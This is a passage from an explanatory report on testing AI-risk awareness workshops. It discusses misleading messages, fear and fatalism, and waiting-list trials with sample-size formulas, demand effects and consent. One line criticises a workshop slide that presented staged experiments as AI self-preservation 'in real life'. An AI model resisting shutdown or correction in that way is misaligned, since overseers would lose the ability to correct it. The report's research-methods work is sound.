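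The errors did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. A campaign should therefore lose little persuasiveness by replacing a false claim with a true one. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may also be weaker for a leaflet than for a chatbot, because a leaflet's writers can check five claims before printing, while a chatbot produces dozens in a few minutes.

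The campaign has to check whether its messages are misleading, because audiences are bad at spotting this. A persuasion test would not have penalised the workshop slide that presented staged experiments as self-preservation "in real life". Fact-checking each sentence is not enough either, since a message can contain only true statements and still leave out every reason for doubt. Before testing any drafts, a campaign could ask a specialist who disagrees with it to read them, and drop those the specialist considers misleading. It would then test only messages it could defend.

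### Fear and fatalism

Alarming messages may frighten people without helping them, or convince them that nothing can be done. No published test of an extinction warning seems to have measured distress or hopelessness before and after, so the available evidence is indirect. The 97 people in Hou and colleagues' experiment who read about catastrophe lost confidence in safety testing, which could be an early sign of fatalism or a fair response to what they had read. In the Cypriot course, agreement that thinking about future uses of AI makes one "shiver with discomfort" rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

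Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* describes the film *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* as designed to instil a deep fear of AI and adds, "It works." This is one reviewer's reaction, so it cannot show how often the film frightens viewers or how long the fear lasts.

A question about concern cannot show on its own whether people understood a message, as data from Alexander's experiment illustrate. A reader found four people who gave the highest possible rating to AI matching humans within a century, turning hostile and defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at only 1 or 2 out of 10. They may have given up hope, though other readers suggested less gloomy explanations, such as that they expected capable people to prevent the disaster. Another reader described a friend who had stopped believing in climate change because the idea was too frightening. Someone like that would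 appear unconvinced in a survey even though the message had upset them.

Organisers would have to ask about these reactions directly to detect them. They could ask people before the talk and again a week later whether worry about AI had disturbed their sleep, and whether they agreed that nothing people do now will make a difference. A comparison group would answer the same questions. If a talk leaves many people hopeless, organisers have a reason to change it, even if it also increases concern and the number of signatures.

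Stronger emotion may not be necessary to get people to act. In the petition experiments, helping people plan when, where and how they would sign produced slightly more extra signatures than arousing outrage and empathy. Speakers on AI could end half of their talks by helping the audience plan a specific task, to see whether this also leaves people less hopeless.

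## How to design a stronger test of a talk or workshop

If a library has more applicants than seats for a workshop on AI, it can test the workshop by choosing at random who attends now and who waits for a repeat session. The people waiting form a comparison group, which the Harvard survey lacked. *How can we successfully recruit depressed people?* describes a trial that used this design in eight London boroughs. People with depression signed themselves up for workshops in places such as libraries and leisure centres, and the comparison group went on a waiting list.

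### A waiting-list trial, step by step

Suppose several libraries want to know whether a one-hour workshop makes people more worried about losing control of advanced AI. They could proceed as follows:

1. Before inviting anyone, the organisers choose one main outcome, such as worry on a scale from 0 to 100 on the day after the workshop. They post the exact questions, the number of people they need and their planned analysis on a public registry.
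2. They advertise the workshop and explain on the sign-up form that a lottery will decide who gets the first date.
3. Everyone who signs up answers a first survey before the lottery.
4. A computer assigns half of each library's applicants to the first date and half to the waiting list. Couples and friends who sign up together get the same date, so that nobody on the waiting list hears the whole argument over dinner.
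5. On the day after the workshop, both groups answer the same questions by email.
6. A month later, both groups answer them again. The people on the waiting list then attend their own workshop.
7. The organisers compare everyone assigned to the first date with everyone assigned to wait, including people who never came or left halfway through.

Nobody should be able to influence or predict the lottery that decides who attends the workshop. A librarian who could see the order of assignments might give the next workshop place to a keen regular. In a Canadian trial described in *In-person 1-day cognitive behavioral therapy-based workshops for postpartum depression*, a computer system kept the order hidden until each person received their assignment.

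Both groups need to answer at the same times, so that any news about AI during the month affects both.

The last step includes people who stayed at home, even though they cannot have learned anything from the workshop, because leaving them out can create a false effect. Suppose 200 people get the first date and the workshop changes nobody's mind. The 150 who come have an average worry of 60, and the 50 who stay away have an average of 40. The average for all 200 is 55, the same as on the waiting list. An organiser who compared only the 150 attenders with the waiting list would report that the workshop raised worry by five points. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, recommends keeping everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

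People who don't answer the later surveys cause a similar problem, especially if the workshop puts them off. A sceptic who found the host annoying may delete the survey email, while an equally sceptical person on the waiting list answers it. Organisers can look for this by comparing the answers that dropouts from each group gave at the start. Estimating the missing answers does not reliably remove the bias, so it is better to follow up with people and pay them a small reward for replying.

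### How many people the trial needs

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains how to work out the size of a trial. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

The effect is the smallest change the organisers want to be able to detect. Six points is a reasonable choice because it is about the size of the average rise at Harvard. The standard deviation, or spread of the answers, could plausibly be 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means that a workshop with no effect would produce a "significant" result one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real six-point effect four times out of five. With these numbers, each group needs 392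 people:

2 × 2.8² × 30² ÷ 6² = 392

The first survey reduces this number because it lets the organisers adjust for differences between people that existed before the workshop, which account for much of the variation in final answers. If starting and final answers have a correlation of 0.7, the starting answers account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the final ones. The trial then needs only 51% of 392, or about 200 people per group.

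Asking several questions about the same worry and averaging the answers can help even more, because a careless answer to one question matters less. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, report that averaging raised the correlation between surveys from about 0.5 to 0.9 in a study of door-to-door canvassing about abortion. The library trial would need 294 people per group at a correlation of 0.5 and 75 at 0.9. But many Americans have settled views on abortion, so 0.9 is probably optimistic for AI. The questions should also all measure the same thing, because an average of worry and support for regulation could stay flat while one rose and the other fell.

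Meeting in groups pushes the number back up. People at the same workshop hear the same host and the same awkward question from the back row, so their answers tend to resemble each other. The effect on sample size is largest if the organisers assign whole groups, for example by drawing lots to decide which libraries hold the workshop first. With 40 people per group and a correlation of 0.02 between members of the same group, the organisers must multiply the sample by:

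1 + (40 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.78

That raises the number of people needed in each half of the trial from 200 to about 356, or nine workshops. Ten would be safer, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few groups. The correlation of 0.02 is also an assumption, and if it were 0.05, each half would need 15 workshops.

Adding another library helps more than enlarging the workshops. At a within-workshop correlation of 0.02, a workshop of 40 provides as much information as about 22 unrelated people, and a workshop of 80 provides as much as about 31.

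If people are randomly assigned one by one, as in the steps above, only those who attend meet as a group. Those on the waiting list do not meet, so they do not influence each other. Bradshaw and Montgomery (2015), in *Randomised controlled trials of group interventions with an individual level comparator*, found that only eight of 37 published trial plans recognised that grouping might affect the two halves of a trial differently. Under the same assumptions, the library trial would need about 278 people in each half, and therefore seven workshops.

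| Design | People per group | Workshops of 40 on the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Final survey only, ignoring grouping | 392 | – |
| First and final surveys, ignoring grouping | 200 | – |
| Both surveys, each person assigned separately | 278 | 7 |
| Both surveys, whole workshops assigned | 356 | 9 |

These figures assume that everyone attends and answers. If a fifth of the people assigned to the workshop don't attend, a six-point effect on those who do averages 4.8 points across the whole group, and the trial needs 56% more people. If only half attend, it needs four times as many. Losing a fifth of the final answers means recruiting another 25%. If a fifth don't attend and a fifth of the final answers are missing, the number of applicants needed nearly doubles, to more than 1,000 for the trial with separate assignment.

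That is too many people for one library but feasible for a network. The AI Safety Awareness Project's library workshops had drawn that many by January 2026, so the project could have run such a trial if it had set the dates at random.

Even this trial might be too small to detect the effect that remains after a month. If a six-point rise faded to four points, detecting the smaller rise would take 2.25 times as many people. An organiser who cares most about lasting change should therefore make the one-month answer the main outcome and plan a larger trial from the start.

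### The effect of being told to wait

A waiting list can distort the comparison if waiting itself affects people. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this with 185 people in Toronto who were worried about their drinking. All received the same personal feedback by post. The researchers told one group that this was the treatment, and told the other that it was just information to read while they waited four weeks for treatment. At the end, 27.6% of the first group and 13.6% of the second were drinking within safe limits. The three planned outcomes showed no overall difference, but people who were ready to change seemed to put off changing if they thought they were waiting for treatment.

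A much larger trial has since weakened the case. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024) randomised 3,388 people who had looked for help online. Those told to wait drank slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only 954 people (28%) answered after a month, so the result is less reliable than you'd expect from a trial this large. Cunningham and colleagues had paid $20 for each returned questionnaire and received 85% of them.

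Waiting probably matters less for opinions about AI, since people can start worrying about AI without attending a workshop. Some applicants might put off reading about AI until their session, which would make the workshop look more effective than it is. Others might start reading because the sign-up form made them curious, which would make it look less effective. Organisers could ask both groups what they had read or watched about AI during the month. They should also keep the wait short. *Beneficial effects of short-term combination exercise training on diverse cognitive functions* describes a trial with a four-week wait, where the organisers sent a letter halfway through so that people would not feel forgotten and drop out.

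### How large demand effects are and how to limit them

Researchers have measured the size of demand effects, though mainly in online studies. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not bring the results closer to the expectation. Offering people 25 cents to confirm the hypothesis increased one effect by 14 percentage points on a website for small paid tasks, but had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey firm. The paper's most pessimistic estimate is that ordinary demand effects add two or three percentage points to a result.

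Other estimates of demand effects are also fairly small. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports economic experiments that deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted. Across 11 tasks, the estimated limits on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On the library's scale that would be about four points, or two-thirds of the effect the trial is designed to detect.

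In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) told participants they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower number than usual. They tried to make well-known effects disappear by asking the two groups in each comparison for opposite things, and failed. But where there was no real effect, the same method created a false one in their larger online samples. This matters to organisers because a few polite answers could make a workshop that changes nobody's mind look successful.

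A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. But a live workshop is a harder case than an online survey. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, which are absent from an automated survey. Only a third of their participants guessed the hypothesis without help, whereas almost anyone could guess a workshop's hypothesis after an hour on the dangers of AI.

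Organisers can reduce the pressure by separating the survey from the speaker. A librarian with no stake in the result can host the session, and the library or a university can send the questionnaire. Emailing it the next day gives people some distance from the host, and the one-month survey gives them more.

Organisers could use a placebo session, such as an hour on tracing family history with the same host, to measure how much attending any library session changes people's answers. If applicants agreed to attend either workshop and learned which one only on arrival, organisers could also fairly compare those who turned up to each, provided that nobody learned the subject early. If half the applicants stayed away, the trial would need about 400 people assigned to each session, ignoring grouping, compared with 800 per group with a waiting list. A placebo cannot completely rule out demand effects,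 though, because only people at the AI workshop would have reason to think the host wants them to fear AI.

The organisers could test for demand effects directly by telling a random half of the workshop group, in the next-day email, that they expect worry to have risen. If that half reports more worry than the other, people are probably adjusting their answers to match what the organisers expect. With 100 people in each half, the test would reliably detect only differences of more than eight points, so finding no difference would not rule out a smaller effect.

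### Testing many messages and reporting the winner

Organisers often want to compare several versions of a workshop, and the more they compare, the more likely they are to be fooled. Suppose they try ten closing stories, none of which makes any difference, and test each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one story will appear to work is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Even if every story works, the top score will probably overstate that story's effect. Suppose each story really adds two points of worry and 40 people hear each one. With the standard deviation and correlation used above, chance would shift each story's result by about 3.4 points in a typical trial. The best of the ten stories would appear to add about seven points on average, but a campaign that built its next workshop around it could expect to add only two.

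The same thing happens when a researcher tests one workshop but measures many outcomes. In the Toronto drinking study, the only outcome that differed significantly overall was the one the researchers added after planning the study. They disclosed this, so readers can treat the result with suspicion.

The simplest statistical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten stories, each result would have to meet a 0.5% threshold, and the trial would need about 70% more people per story to keep the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Neither method corrects the winner's inflated score, so the organisers need to retest the winner on new people and report that result along with the first-round scores of all ten stories.

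*CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reporting randomised trials, makes selective reporting easier to spot. Researchers who follow it state where readers can find the registration, analysis plan and data, and declare funding and conflicts of interest. It also includes a diagram for showing how many people passed through each stage of a trial.

### Consent, anonymity and the organiser's aims

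Kestin and Soares told their Harvard audience how they would use the answers. Because the survey was voluntary and anonymous, they judged that it was not human subjects research, which normally requires ethical review. A waiting-list trial places more demands on people, because the organisers decide by lottery when they can attend and write to them for a month. A university's ethics board would normally review such a plan. Volunteers without a board could ask a local university to review their plan.

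The form should explain the lottery, the number of surveys and what will happen to the answers. People who don't want to take part in research should still be able to attend a workshop, perhaps through a few seats kept out of the lottery. Otherwise, a public library would require patrons to answer questions to use a public service. Apart from this concern, a lottery is a fair way to allocate limited seats, since everyone who waits eventually gets the same workshop.

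Full anonymity is difficult when the organisers need email addresses for the follow-up, but they can promise confidentiality. Each person gets a random code, and their answers carry only that code. One person outside the campaign keeps the list that links codes to addresses and deletes it after the last survey. In a workshop of 20, a job title and an age may be enough to identify someone, so the organisers should publish such details only for the trial as a whole.

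The organisers should also state on the form what they want. It could read: "The group that wrote this workshop believes advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and campaigns for stricter laws. We want to know whether the workshop changes people's views, in either direction." Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that this honesty would do little harm to the test, and they argue that researchers may often have no need to deceive participants to prevent demand effects. If the organisers use a placebo session, they can keep the subject secret until people arrive without lying to anyone, as long as they name both subjects on the form and explain that the subject will be chosen at random.

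### A version for volunteers with no budget

Volunteers who already plan to repeat a workshop can run a small trial with little more work than a few emails. They open sign-ups for both dates together, four weeks apart, and accept only people who can make either. Everyone answers three questions on a free online form. The volunteers then use a spreadsheet to put the names in random order and give the first half the earlier date. The day before the second workshop, they send everyone the same three questions. The first group answers about four weeks after its workshop, and the second group answers before attending.

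This design needs only two surveys and measures change that has lasted for most of a month. It does not include a next-day result, so if the groups look the same, the volunteers will not know whether the workshop had no effect or the effect faded. They also have no placebo, no rewards for people who answer, and probably no independent host.

The greatest loss in a small trial is precision. With 30 people in each group, full attendance and a correlation of 0.7 between surveys, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. A typical talk is likely to achieve far less, so one small trial that finds no effect is no reason to cancel the workshop. If volunteers in nine towns each ran the same workshop with the same questions, their combined results could detect a lasting difference of six points. They would have to agree to this beforehand and include every town's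 results, since towns with disappointing results might otherwise not send them in.

If a workshop attracts too few applicants for a lottery, its organizers can still survey participants before and after, and include a question about a danger the workshop does not mention, such as pandemics. If worry about pandemics rises as much as worry about AI, the questionnaire or the mood of the event is a more likely cause than the workshop's argument.
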